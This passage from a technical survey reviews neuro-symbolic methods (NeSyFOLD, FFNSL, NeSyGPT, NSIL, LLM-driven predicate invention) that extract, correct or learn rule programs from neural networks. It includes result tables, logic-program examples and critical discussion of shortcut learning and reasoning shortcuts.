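Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six sets of classes from the Places dataset. They measured the share of training images classified through an undesired concept. An image counts if the rules that lead to its class include a predicate with an undesired name. Each cell shows this share before and after retraining.

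| Images | Classified through an undesired concept | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 |
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 |
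| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 |
| Mean | 45% → 19% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 |

On three of the six sets, the undesired concepts almost disappeared from the rules without any loss of accuracy, but on the other three, the rules still used them for 29% to 47% of the images.

The set with bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens did worst. Its corrected program, with `target` and `X` left out, is

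```
kitchen  :- cabinet2_wall2, not ab1.
bedroom  :- bed2.
bathroom :- sink1_toilet1.
bathroom :- not bed1, not ab2.
bedroom  :- bed1.
ab1      :- not cabinet1, bed2.
ab2      :- not wall1, not wall3.
```

Cabinets and walls are the two undesired concepts for kitchens, yet the program's only kitchen rule requires a filter named after both. Kitchens make up a third of the images, so this rule probably accounts for most of the 47%. Walls are also undesired for bathrooms, but the second bathroom rule still depends on them through a double negation. It requires `not ab2`, which holds only if `wall1` or `wall3` is active.

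Padalkar and colleagues warn that accuracy falls if a person forbids a concept that the network needs, such as beds for bedrooms. Cabinets may be such a concept for kitchens, which would explain both why the rule persisted and why accuracy dropped by eight points.

In the program for desert roads, driveways and highways, the correction produced a new rule of the kind it was meant to remove. Filters named after the sky affected desert roads only through exceptions before retraining, but the retrained program contains the rule `desert_road :- sky2`.

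### What the extractor cannot detect

The fall from 45% to 19% is a change in the extracted rules. It is weak evidence about the network, because NeSyFOLD's rule learner and naming procedure identified the problem, supplied the concept vectors and measured the success of the correction. If the network uses the sky in a way that they miss, the loss does not target that use and the final measurement does not count it.

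The corrected programs refer to 6.5 filters on average, but the network's final layers still receive the output of all 512. A response to the sky that stays below a filter's threshold can still affect those layers. The sky may also influence a filter that has another name, because each filter's name is based on only ten images.

The drop in fidelity adds to the doubt, because it makes the corrected rules a less reliable guide to the network than the original rules were. Disagreement between the rules and the network rose from 10% to 17% of the test images after retraining. For desert roads and highways, it rose from 9% to 23%.

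Some of the improvement may also come from the shorter programs, which have a third as many conditions. An image is therefore less likely to meet one with an undesired name, whatever the network has learned. Padalkar and colleagues compare the retrained network only with the original. Retraining another copy for 50 epochs with randomly chosen concept vectors would show how much of the change comes from the choice of concepts.

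The objection is weaker for the combined model. If its rules contain no filter that responds to the sky, the sky cannot affect its answer, but this conclusion depends on the filters being named correctly.

### Testing without the rules

Changing the sky in test images would measure each network's dependence on it directly, without using the extracted rules. One could replace the sky in test photographs of desert roads with plain grey or with the sky from a street scene, then run both the original and the retrained network on them. If, for example, the original network's accuracy fell by 20 points and the retrained network's by 2, retraining would have made the network less dependent on the sky, regardless of how the filters are labelled. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image would show how much of each drop comes from the editing itself.

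A more practical test would use photographs from another source to see whether the correction helps where the shortcut fails. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network with lower accuracy on the original images could have higher accuracy on others, but they did not test this. A new source would differ in many ways, so a gain there would not prove that the sky was the reason.

An experiment in *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) shows why such tests matter. It used generated scenes of simple objects in which a shortcut works during training but fails in the test. For example, one class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in all training and validation images but randomly coloured in the test images. A convolutional network was 99.6% accurate on the validation images but only 70.3% on the test images.

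Stammer and colleagues then corrected the network's explanations, which were heatmaps of the areas that mattered for its answer. They marked the relevant objects in each training image and penalised the network if its heatmap differed. Afterwards, the heatmaps focused more clearly on the right objects, which suggested that the correction had worked, but test accuracy was still only 70.8%. A heatmap can show that the cube affected the network's answer, but not whether the network used the cube's shape or its colour.

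On a larger dataset with seven classes, the same procedure did work, raising test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. Stammer and colleagues also built a system that first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, so that feedback can refer to these attributes directly. Using the true class definitions as feedback raised its test accuracy on the smaller dataset from 81.7% to 91.3%. This supports correcting named concepts, as NeSyBiCor does, although Stammer and colleagues' system learned its attributes from labelled objects, whereas NeSyBiCor infers its concepts from filters.

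### Editing the rules of an X-ray classifier

Another way to correct a network is to edit its rules and train a new network to reproduce the edited rules' answers. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, did this with a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The network was 96.2% accurate, and the rules that ERIC extracted from it were 94.5% accurate with 98.2% fidelity. A clinician removed three filters from the rules, two of which responded to the right collarbone, and added two for the areas where the airways enter the lungs. The edited rules were 94.8% accurate, and a much smaller network trained this way reached 93.8%.

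The new network probably did not learn the clinician's reasons. The original and edited rules are both right on at least 89% of the images, so they provide almost the same training labels. Nothing in these labels would make the new network use the airways instead of the collarbone.

Ngan and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the rules, in which they removed filters from the original network. When they kept only the filters for the four regions in the edited rules, networks trained on its answers came close to the original accuracy. When they kept only the filters for the collarbones and the lower corners of the lungs, the original network's accuracy fell to 54.8%, close to guessing. Pleural effusion typically shows in the lower lungs, so a region's medical relevance did not reliably predict whether this network used it.

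### Rules about a classifier's mistakes

Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, use rules to describe the images that a network gets wrong, and then add similar images to the training data. The network's answer acts as a default, and the rules describe its exceptions. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the network on a validation set. For each class on which it does poorly, the images it gets wrong become the positive examples and those it gets right become the negative ones.
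2. Describe every image with facts, such as the type, colour, size, material and direction of each vehicle. These facts come from outside the network.
3. Give the examples to three rule learners: FOLD-R++, Popper and FastLAS. With different settings, this makes 21 runs per class. Keep a description if at least a third of all the learned rules agree with it.
4. Add training images that fit the description, and continue training.

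One of the resulting rules is

```
hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), dirtbike(V1), north(V1).
```

In English, an image is hard for the network if it contains a dirt bike that faces north.

Collevati and colleagues created the weaknesses deliberately, to check whether the rules would reveal them. They generated 10,000 images of toy-like vehicles in which five types, including dirt bikes, each made up only 0.05% of the vehicles. They also put similar types into different classes, such as dirt bikes under motorcycles and mountain bikes under bicycles. In the hardest version, with nine classes, the network did poorly on four. The table shows its recall, the share of vehicles in a class that it classifies correctly.

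| Class | Vehicles in the added images | Recall at first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban bicycle | Utility bikes facing north or south | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Sports motorcycle | Dirt bikes facing north | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| Specialised bus | Articulated buses facing north | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| Off-road car | Rubber pickup trucks | 92% | 98% | 97% |

The first round added 500 images for each rare type, and the second added 500 more of utility bikes facing north. Recall on the other five classes never fell by more than two points.

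Collevati and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of 11 kinds of vehicle from ImageNet, a large public collection. GPT-4.1 drafted the facts about each photograph, and the researchers corrected them. One round of repair raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%, but accuracy on vans fell from 88.0% to 85.8%. A second round with 500 extra photographs of minivans did not help (85.5%). The researchers conclude that more balanced data probably cannot fix the remaining errors. However, they ran the second round at a hundred-thousandth of the original learning rate, so the network could hardly change and the failure is weak evidence about the rule.

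No learner did best in every test. On the generated images, FOLD-R++ found the rare type for all nine weak classes across the different versions, while Popper missed three. FastLAS often ran out of time on the full validation set. On the photographs, FastLAS found all four rare types but needed 408 rules. FOLD-R++ found three types, and Popper found one and produced only three rules in total. Collevati and colleagues suggest that Popper's results were weaker partly because its rules cannot contain `not`. The descriptions they finally selected contain no negated conditions either.

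This loop avoids NeSyBiCor's circularity because it uses correct labels, not the extracted rules, to determine whether the repair worked. It also supports a weaker conclusion, since a rule about north-facing dirt bikes describes where the network fails but not which filters are responsible.

Collevati and colleagues used the same validation images to find the errors, choose how long to retrain and measure the improvement, so the gains may be smaller on new images. They also did not compare their repair with simpler repairs. On the photographs, all four rules from the first round only name a type of vehicle that was rare in training, which a count of the training images would also have shown.

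## Using a network's outputs as facts for a rule learner

NeSyFOLD has to find names for its predicates after training. This is less of a problem when a network already recognises things that have names, such as playing cards or digits. A rule learner can then take the network's outputs as facts and look for rules about something the network does not predict, such as who wins a card game. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) works this way.

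The main example is a game called Follow Suit. Four players each play one card, and the highest card in player 1's suit wins. Each training example consists of four card images and the number of the winning player. FFNSL has to learn the rules of the game from these examples.

### From card images to rules

1. A network trained beforehand on labelled card images assigns each image to one of 52 cards, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
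2. FFNSL turns these answers into facts. For example, `card(2, jack, hearts)` means that player 2 played the jack of hearts.
3. It takes the lowest of the four confidences, multiplies it by 100, rounds down and adds 1. The result is the penalty for getting this trick (one round of four cards) wrong. Confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94 give a penalty of 81.
4. A rule learner, either ILASP or FastLAS, searches for the answer set program with the lowest cost:

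```
cost = length of the program + penalties of all the examples it gets wrong
```

FOLD-SE-M builds its rules one condition at a time, whereas ILASP and FastLAS compare whole programs and return the one that minimizes their objective function. The user has to specify which rules a program may contain. For Follow Suit, the user permits 96 rules and also supplies a definition of "higher rank".

From images of a standard deck, ILASP learned the following program, shown here with simpler variable names and without some conditions that only state a variable's type:

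```
winner(X) :- player(X), not p1(X).
p1(X) :- suit(1,S), suit(X,T), S != T.
p1(X) :- suit(1,S), suit(Y,S), rank_higher(Y,X).
```

A player wins unless `p1` applies to them. `p1` applies to players whose suit differs from player 1's and to players whose card ranks below another card in player 1's suit. This is a default rule with two exceptions, and ILASP invented `p1` as the abnormality predicate.

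The set-up largely determined this form. Cunnington and colleagues gave ILASP two templates, "X wins if `p1`" and "X wins unless `p1`", and did not allow `not` in the rules for `p1`. The winner is the player nobody beats. This is hard to express without negation, so only the second template suits the game.

### Outweighing a misread card

Suppose FFNSL has only three tricks to learn from, and compare the correct program with a simpler one in which the highest card wins, whatever its suit. The correct program has length 11 and the simpler one has length 5, if we count every predicate and comparison, including those to the left of `:-`.

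| Cards as the network reads them | Actual winner | Penalty | Correct program | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10♥, J♥, 4♣, 8♠ | 2 | 81 | 2 | 2 |
| 5♥, 9♥, K♣, 2♠ | 2 | 98 | 2 | 3 |
| 6♦, 3♦, Q♠, 7♣ | 3 | 56 | 1 | 3 |

In the third trick, player 3 played the queen of diamonds, but the network classified it as the queen of spades with a confidence of 0.55. As a result, the correct program gets this trick wrong and the simpler one gets it right. The correct program still has the lower total, at 11 + 56 = 67 against 5 + 98 = 103, so the learner selects it.

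If the network had misread the queen with a confidence of 0.99, the penalty would be 100 and the correct program's total would be 111, so the learner would select the simpler program. It would also select the simpler program if every penalty were 10, because that program's total would be 15, compared with 21 for the correct one. With more tricks, correct readings would usually outweigh the error in either case, because they all support the same program.

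### When the images change

Cunnington and colleagues tested FFNSL on four tasks. In each task, they replaced a growing share of the training images with images unlike those the network had learned from.

| Task | The network recognises | The rules predict | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Suit | 52 playing cards | The winner | Cards from other decks, some on a background of standard cards |
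| Sudoku | Handwritten digits | Whether a grid is valid | Digits rotated by 90 degrees |
| Crop yield | 38 combinations of plant and disease | Poor, moderate or strong yield | Photographs with altered colours |
| Indoor scenes | 67 kinds of room or place | One of five broader groups, such as "home" | Blurred, recoloured and upside-down photographs |

The baselines, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and neural networks, received the recognition network's answers in place of the images. Cunnington and colleagues tested the learned rules on correct facts, so that misread test images could not lower the rules' scores.

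For Follow Suit, FFNSL learned from 104 tricks. Its rules were far more accurate than the baselines until 90% of the tricks used another deck. The baselines came close only with 100 times as many tricks. Above 90%, FFNSL's accuracy stayed between about 70% and 100% with two decks whose cards only looked different, but fell to around 40% with the hardest deck.

Confidence contributed less to this than one would expect from the design. On the Captain America deck, one of the two easier ones, the standard network recognised only 7% of the cards, but 96% of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.95. Penalties based on such confidences worked no better than a constant penalty of 10. A second network, designed to be less confident about unfamiliar images, produced more useful penalties. In Follow Suit, however, they clearly improved the rules only with the hardest deck. On Sudoku, confidence-based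 penalties helped with both networks.

The rules and definitions that the user supplies probably matter more. For 9-by-9 Sudoku grids, Cunnington and colleagues gave FFNSL definitions of which cells share a row, column or block. The standard random forest, which lacked this information, failed completely. When they added inputs showing whether matching digits shared a row, column or block, the random forest did about as well as FFNSL. They point out that these inputs gave it even more information than FFNSL had.

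The two tasks with photographs are easier than they sound. The crop task pairs real images with synthetic yields. The indoor-scene program has one rule for each of the 67 scenes, such as `label(4) :- image(classroom)`, so it is a lookup table with no exceptions. FFNSL recovered the whole table as long as fewer than half of the training photographs had been changed.

Even with good rules, the system's accuracy in use depends on the network supplying correct facts. When the test images changed too, accuracy fell roughly in line with the network's ability to recognise them. With one of the harder decks, the baselines overtook FFNSL once more than 80% of the tricks had changed, but only because they nearly always chose player 1, who wins 38.6% of the tricks.

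### What the rules describe

The fidelity of FFNSL's rules is undefined because the card network does not predict who wins. The learner fits the program to the task's labels, and the program describes the task in terms of the network's outputs, not how the network recognises a jack of hearts.

The program can therefore change when only the network's readings change. In one run with a Batman deck in every trick, ILASP learned that the highest card wins, whatever its suit. The rules of the game were the same, but the network's readings no longer supported the condition about suits. In a task about crops, one rule linked the disease bacterial spot to poor yields at location 18. After Cunnington and colleagues altered the colours in all the training photographs, the new program linked the disease to moderate yields at location 7, because the network was misreading the plants.

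A wrong program can thus be a sign that the network misreads cards, at least if someone already knows the right rules. We learn little about the network from a correct program, since any network that reads cards well would lead to the same one. Explaining a network that predicts the winner directly from the images would require using that network's predictions as the labels, as Trepan does.

### Foundation models as the network

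FFNSL needs a suitable network for each task, and training one usually takes many labelled images. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) presents NeSyGPT, which instead starts with BLIP, a general model that answers questions about images. NeSyGPT fine-tunes BLIP on questions such as "which suit is this?" and passes the answers to ILASP or FastLAS. NeSyGPT can express the same exceptions as FFNSL, but it ignores BLIP's confidence in each answer because it gives all examples in a task the same penalty.

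With one labelled image per card, BLIP recognised 98% of the cards in a standard 52-card deck. ILASP then learned the rules of Follow Suit from only ten tricks, even with ten players.

Cunnington and colleagues also asked GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models, to write the rules from BLIP's answers. It added two digits successfully but failed on a task called Even9Plus, in which the answer is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise.

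NeSyGPT also did well on the smaller set of generated scenes that Stammer and colleagues used, in which a cube is always grey in training but not in the test. With 70,000 images for fine-tuning, BLIP listed every object and all its properties correctly in 93% of the test images, and the whole system classified 98.5% correctly. With 9,000 images, BLIP's lists were fully correct for only 41%, but the system still classified 86% to 87% correctly. A single wrong colour makes a list count as incorrect, but it may not change the classification because the rules depend on only a few objects.

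The preference for short programs may have helped the learner avoid the shortcut. If all the relevant cubes in training are grey, adding the condition "grey" makes a rule longer without making it fit better. But for the same reason, the learner would drop a condition that matters if the rule fit the training images equally well without it.

Stein and Naik (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that prompting foundation models and combining them with symbolic programs can replace training special-purpose networks from scratch.

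### Objects, assumptions and exceptions

Unlike a card image, most images show several objects. *Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning* (Jacob, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses slot attention to divide an image into separate objects. Small networks then predict each object's shape, colour, size and position, and these predictions become facts such as `blue(object_3)`.

Their rule learner produces programs in assumption-based argumentation, a formalism in which a rule can rest on an assumption that holds unless its contrary is proved. One can translate each assumption into a `not`, so this amounts to a default rule with exceptions. For images that contain a blue square, the learner found these rules, shown with the assumption as a `not` and simpler names:

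```
class1(A) :- in(A,B), square(B), not ab(B).
ab(B) :- red(B).
ab(B) :- green(B).
```

The learned rule places an image in the class if it contains a square, unless that square is red or green. The images contain only three colours, so this is equivalent to the rule that generated them, "contains a blue square", which has no exceptions. As with FOLD-SE-M, an "unless" in the program can come entirely from the rule learner.

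The difference matters when the list of exceptions is incomplete. In Stammer and colleagues' scenes, one class consists of images with a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. The learned rule requires a sphere that is neither large nor brown, green, cyan, red, blue or grey. It does not require the large blue sphere, and it accepts small purple spheres because purple is not on the list.

Overall accuracy on these scenes was 69%, compared with 65% for an ordinary convolutional network and 85% for a system that uses a neural network for the final classification. On six tasks with simpler shapes, accuracy ranged from 75% to 99%. The learner used ten positive and ten negative examples for each task, and its running time grew quickly when Jacob and colleagues added more. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) builds on this work by classifying an image with earlier cases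 that count for or against each class.

### Training the network and the rules together

All of these systems need labels for the individual cards, digits or objects. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) introduced NSIL, which needs only the label for the task. In the addition task, for example, it receives two images of digits and their sum, but no labels for the digits.

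NSIL starts with an untrained network and an initial program that can produce every label, then alternates between two steps. It first trains the network to give higher probability to readings that produce the right label under the current program. If the program adds the two digits and the label is 3, these readings are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. It then learns a new program from examples weighted to favor keeping or changing parts of the old one.

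Suppose the current program gives the label 3 to the pairs (0,4), (1,2) and (2,3), and the system misses 95% of the examples with that label. NSIL divides 95 by three and puts a weight of about 32 against each pair. But if the network reads images labelled 3 as (1,2) with an average confidence of 75%, that pair also gets a weight of 75 in its favour, which outweighs the 32 against it. The next program should therefore keep the label 3 for (1,2) and change the label for the other two pairs.

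On Even9Plus, NSIL learned

```
result(A,B,C) :- even(A), C = B.
result(A,B,C) :- not even(A), plus_nine(B,C).
```

The `not` here is a negated condition that separates two cases. NSIL can also learn defaults with exceptions, because it uses ILASP and FastLAS. In another task, it learned programs with several answer sets, one for each solution, whereas a stratified program can have at most one answer set.

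With all 24,000 training pairs, NSIL was 98% accurate on Even9Plus, the same as FFNSL with a network trained on labelled digits. With 5% of the pairs, NSIL was slightly more accurate than FFNSL on Even9Plus (95% against 93%) and less accurate on addition (88% against 92%).

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

When a network learns its concepts only from task labels, it can attach the wrong meaning to a predicate and still give the right answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse such cases, known as reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and conclude that they are difficult to deal with.

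Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example in which a network has to recognise the digits 0 to 3 but is trained only on the facts that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 add up to 3. If the network reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, both sums are still right. Eight one-to-one ways of reading the digits satisfy both sums, and seven of them are shortcuts. The error appears only in a new task, such as adding a 1 and a 3, where the network with the swap would read 2 and 3 and the system would answer 5 instead of 4.

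More training on the same labels does not help, because all eight readings fit them perfectly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) establish this link formally by relating shortcuts to the optima of the training loss.

Follow Suit could have the same problem if the network learned from the winners alone. The rules only check whether two suits are the same, so the network could assign the four suit names in any of 24 ways without changing any winner. FFNSL avoids this by training the network on labelled cards.

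Exceptions are especially easy to confuse. Suppose birds fly unless they are penguins or ostriches, and the labels cover only whether each bird flies. A network that mistakes every penguin for an ostrich and every ostrich for a penguin still gets every label right, since both exceptions block the same rule. The program would look sensible, but its justification for why a penguin doesn't fly would be the exception for ostriches.

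Some tasks rule out such a swap. If the training data include sums of all pairs of digits, the zeros can be identified because only two zeros add up to 0. The ones can then be identified because only a 0 and a 1 add up to 1, and so on up to 9. This helps explain why NSIL's network recognised 99% of individual digits after training on sums. But Cunnington and colleagues noticed a shortcut in another task, where the network could get the right label for some examples by reading any one of the images as a 1.

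### Finding and removing shortcuts

Takemura and colleagues check for shortcuts before training. They write the known constraints as an answer set program, exclude the intended reading and use a solver to look for any other reading that satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds one, the user can add a constraint or label a few images. In the example with eight readings, labelling a 0 leaves two, and then labelling a 1 leaves only the intended reading.

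Looking only for pairs of concepts that could trade places can miss shortcuts. Suppose the constraints on three outputs require only that each be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy them, but swapping any two values in one of these readings breaks a constraint. Checking all readings can take very long in large problems. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

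Their theory also assumes that the network gives each digit a different label, which ordinary training does not guarantee. One of their examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the constraints 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended labelling satisfies these constraints with a different label for each digit. But a network that labels 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gets every sum right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The solver can also find such labellings if the user drops the assumption.

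Other remedies change the network or its training. Takemura and colleagues describe BEARS, which estimates the network's uncertainty about its concepts in order to detect shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototype-based networks, meant to make the model rely on the right evidence in the image.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026), Takemura and Inoue distinguished two kinds of shortcut. Some satisfy the constraints without solving the intended task, and others arise because the network learns the wrong concepts from biased data. Their method encodes rules and constraints in one matrix, through which the training signal can reach the network. They found that how a system connects its logic to its network strongly affects whether shortcuts occur, so two systems with the same rules and labels can differ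 in what their predicates mean.

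## Language models as the source of predicates

In FFNSL and NeSyGPT, a person chose the predicates, such as the rank and suit of a card, and a network only had to recognise them. A language model can choose the predicates too. When a system learns rules about texts or images, a language model can do up to three jobs:

- propose the vocabulary, for example `leather` and `expensive` for rules about shoes
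- decide which of these predicates hold of each text or image
- write the rules

Most of the systems below use a separate rule learner or search program to find the rules. That choice affects whether the rules can have exceptions, because many such learners lack negation as failure.

### From a shoe description to a rule

Yang, Wu and Yue (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use language models for the vocabulary and the facts. Their field, inductive logic programming (ILP), searches for logic programs that fit a set of examples, and an expert normally has to specify which predicates the programs may contain. Their pipeline starts from short texts instead. One text describes a black, formal leather shoe that is expensive and very comfortable, and ends by stating that the shoe is suitable for business. The pipeline has four steps:

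1. A language model called the Actor reads a few of the texts. It proposes a predicate to learn, such as `suitable_for_business`, and others to describe the shoes. It also sets limits on the rules, such as their maximum length.
2. A second language model, the Critic, looks for missing, redundant or irrelevant predicates, while ordinary code checks the syntax. The Actor revises its proposal until it passes, for at most five rounds.
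3. A third, the Translator, turns every text into facts.
4. A rule learner called MAXSYNTH searches for the program with the lowest cost, which is the program's size plus its false positives and false negatives.

The Translator produces these facts for the example, and turns the final sentence of the text into the label:

```
black(shoe1).      formal_shoes(shoe1).   leather(shoe1).
expensive(shoe1).  very_comfortable(shoe1).
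```

Yang and colleagues give the following illustration of what the learner might return, shown here with a shorter name for the conclusion:

```
suitable(X) :- expensive(X), formal_shoes(X).
suitable(X) :- synthetic_leather(X), very_comfortable(X).
```

The texts come from rules that the researchers wrote, so one can compare the learned program with those rules. The first original rule also requires black leather, and the second also requires casual shoes. The learned program would therefore accept an expensive formal shoe in red canvas. MAXSYNTH is likely to omit such conditions, because a condition that prevents only one error adds as much to the program's size as it removes in errors.

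These rules are Horn clauses, so they cannot have exceptions. The shoes come in five colours, so expressing "formal shoes are suitable unless they are red" would take four rules, one for each of the other colours. The two versions agree on all five colours, but only the default rule would also count a formal shoe in a new colour, such as green, as suitable.

Yang and colleagues tested the pipeline on shoes and on Zendo, a game in which a scene of coloured pieces has to satisfy a hidden rule, such as containing a small blue piece that touches a red one. Each dataset has 100 texts based on two rules, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. In the two baselines, the language model writes the rules itself. HypoGeniC writes them in English, and Iterative Hypothesis Refinement (IHR) can also write them as program code.

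| Language model | Shoes, IHR | Shoes, HypoGeniC | Shoes, pipeline | Zendo, IHR | Zendo, HypoGeniC | Zendo, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 52% | 88% | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 75% | 88% | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 70% | 88% | 47% | 70% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | failed | 83% | 88% | failed | 47% | 80% |

The pipeline was the most accurate on Zendo with every model, but IHR beat it by 7 to 10 points on shoes wherever IHR worked at all. The pipeline's accuracy hardly depended on the language model, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the solver doing the reasoning. The texts probably helped too, because they follow a few fixed sentence patterns that name every attribute outright, so the Translator has little to interpret.

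### Features that call for judgement

Real texts rarely state their attributes plainly. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora et al., 2024) uses language models to judge attributes such as whether a scientific abstract's rigour is low, medium or high. In one version, the researchers chose the features and Llama 2 filled in the values. In the other, GPT-4o proposed features from 40 examples and a description of the task, and wrote a question for each feature. The smaller GPT-4o mini then answered these questions for every text.

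The researchers tested the method on five datasets. The table compares the features with two other ways of representing a text. Word weights record which words a text contains, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. SciBERT embeddings are lists of 768 numbers from a network trained on scientific text. They often work well, but a reader can't interpret them. The figures for the first two datasets use the researchers' own features, and the rest use GPT-4o's.

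| Task | Generated features | Word weights | SciBERT embeddings | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a coronavirus paper is cited more than the median | 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| An expert jury's grade for a Czech research article, from 1 to 5 | 36% | 34% | 41% | 18% |
| Which of 77 requests a bank customer is making | 59% | 77% | – | 1% |
| Whether a sentence from a white supremacist forum is hate speech | 65% | 87% | – | 87% |
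| The kind of hazard in a food recall | 93% | 91% | – | 37% |

Balek and colleagues describe the features as similar to SciBERT in predictive performance, but they compared the two on only two datasets, where the features were 3 and 5 points behind. The figure for hate speech understates how well the features perform, since always answering "no" is 87% accurate there. The features helped detect 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for word weights.

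These figures come from classifiers that combine many decision trees, so none of them measures a readable rule set. The study uses rules for a different purpose, to suggest how to improve an article. The method pairs two ordinary rules that differ in one feature. For example, one rule assigns a bad grade to chemistry articles with medium rigour, and the other assigns a good grade to those with high rigour, so the method recommends raising the rigour.

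Each of these rules is a plain conjunction with no exceptions. For example, about 70 chemistry articles had medium rigour, and 50 of them got a bad grade. The method reports this as 71% confidence and doesn't look for exceptions. At its default settings, FOLD-SE-M would treat the other 20 as possible exceptions and look for features they share.

Balek and colleagues also asked 41 people to rate the relevance of the features that GPT-4o had proposed, on a scale from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (relevant). Each person rated 20 features for one dataset. Of the 100 features, 27 had an average rating of at least 4, 50 were between 3 and 4, 19 were between 2 and 3, and four were below 2. The ratings are evidence that the features are plausible, but the raters did not judge whether the features' values were correct.

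### Predicates that no text mentions

Some useful predicates do not appear in any description and have to be invented. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine poker hands, from one pair to royal flush. They disguised each hand as a train, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers, so that the language models could not rely on knowing poker. When they asked a model what the data described, it identified a well-known puzzle about trains and did not mention poker.

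The language model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes the definition of a new predicate in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog then runs the definition on a sample of the examples and reports the results separately for positives and negatives. In one run for "one pair", the model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that the predicate was also true of negative examples, and the model then found the repeated rank. After at most three rounds, a rule learner called Aleph searches for rules that use the new predicates.

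Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts when the cards had no fixed order. With predicates from seven language models, it found the correct rule in 58% of trials. Asking the models to criticise their own predicates raised this to 73%, and checking the predicates with Prolog raised it to 80%. For one model, QwQ-32B, self-criticism reduced the success rate from 62% to 49%.

In the examples that Yu and colleagues print, negation appears only in predicates that the language model wrote. Translated back into poker terms and slightly simplified, the rules for a straight include

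```
straight(H) :- consecutive(H).
consecutive(H) :- min_rank(H,Min), max_rank(H,Max),
                  Max = Min + 4, not duplicate_rank(H).
```

Aleph learned the first rule, and the language model wrote the second. Someone who reads only the learned rule will miss the condition about duplicates.

The choice of negative examples also removed the need for some exceptions. The learned rule for one pair is `one_pair(H) :- duplicate_rank(H)`, which is also true of two pairs and a full house. It counts as correct because the negative examples for each hand are all lower-ranking. If they had included higher-ranking hands, a natural definition would have been a default with exceptions: a hand with a repeated rank is one pair unless it has three of a kind or a second pair.

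### Programs about images

Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, apply the same division of labour to images. A vision-language model lists relevant objects, properties and actions from a set of positive and negative examples, then records which of these it finds in each image. A search algorithm combines the results into the most accurate program it can find in ten seconds.

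These programs can contain `and`, `or`, `not` and, for some tasks, `xor` (exactly one of two conditions holds). They can therefore express exceptions, such as `cake and not candles` for "a cake, unless there are candles", and the `not` can contain further exceptions. Unlike FOLD-SE-M, however, the search does not look for a default first and then for its exceptions.

Five vision-language models averaged 57% to 63% accuracy across five datasets when they wrote a rule in English and applied it themselves, where guessing would give 50%. With program search, the same models reached 66% to 71%. As a control, Wüst and colleagues gave the models the lists of objects and actions and again asked for a rule. The models did no better than with the images (56% to 62%), so the improvement comes from the search, not the lists.

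A program with a `not` can still fit the data by accident. In one task, the correct rule was that the scene contains a small metal cube and a small metal sphere. With Qwen3-VL, the search found "red object xor not gold metallic cylinder", which fits 19 of the 20 examples. This program is true of scenes that contain both a red object and a gold metallic cylinder, or neither. When Wüst and colleagues removed "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary, accuracy on the dataset rose by 13 points. A person can make this kind of correction only because the vocabulary is explicit.

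### Language models that write the rules

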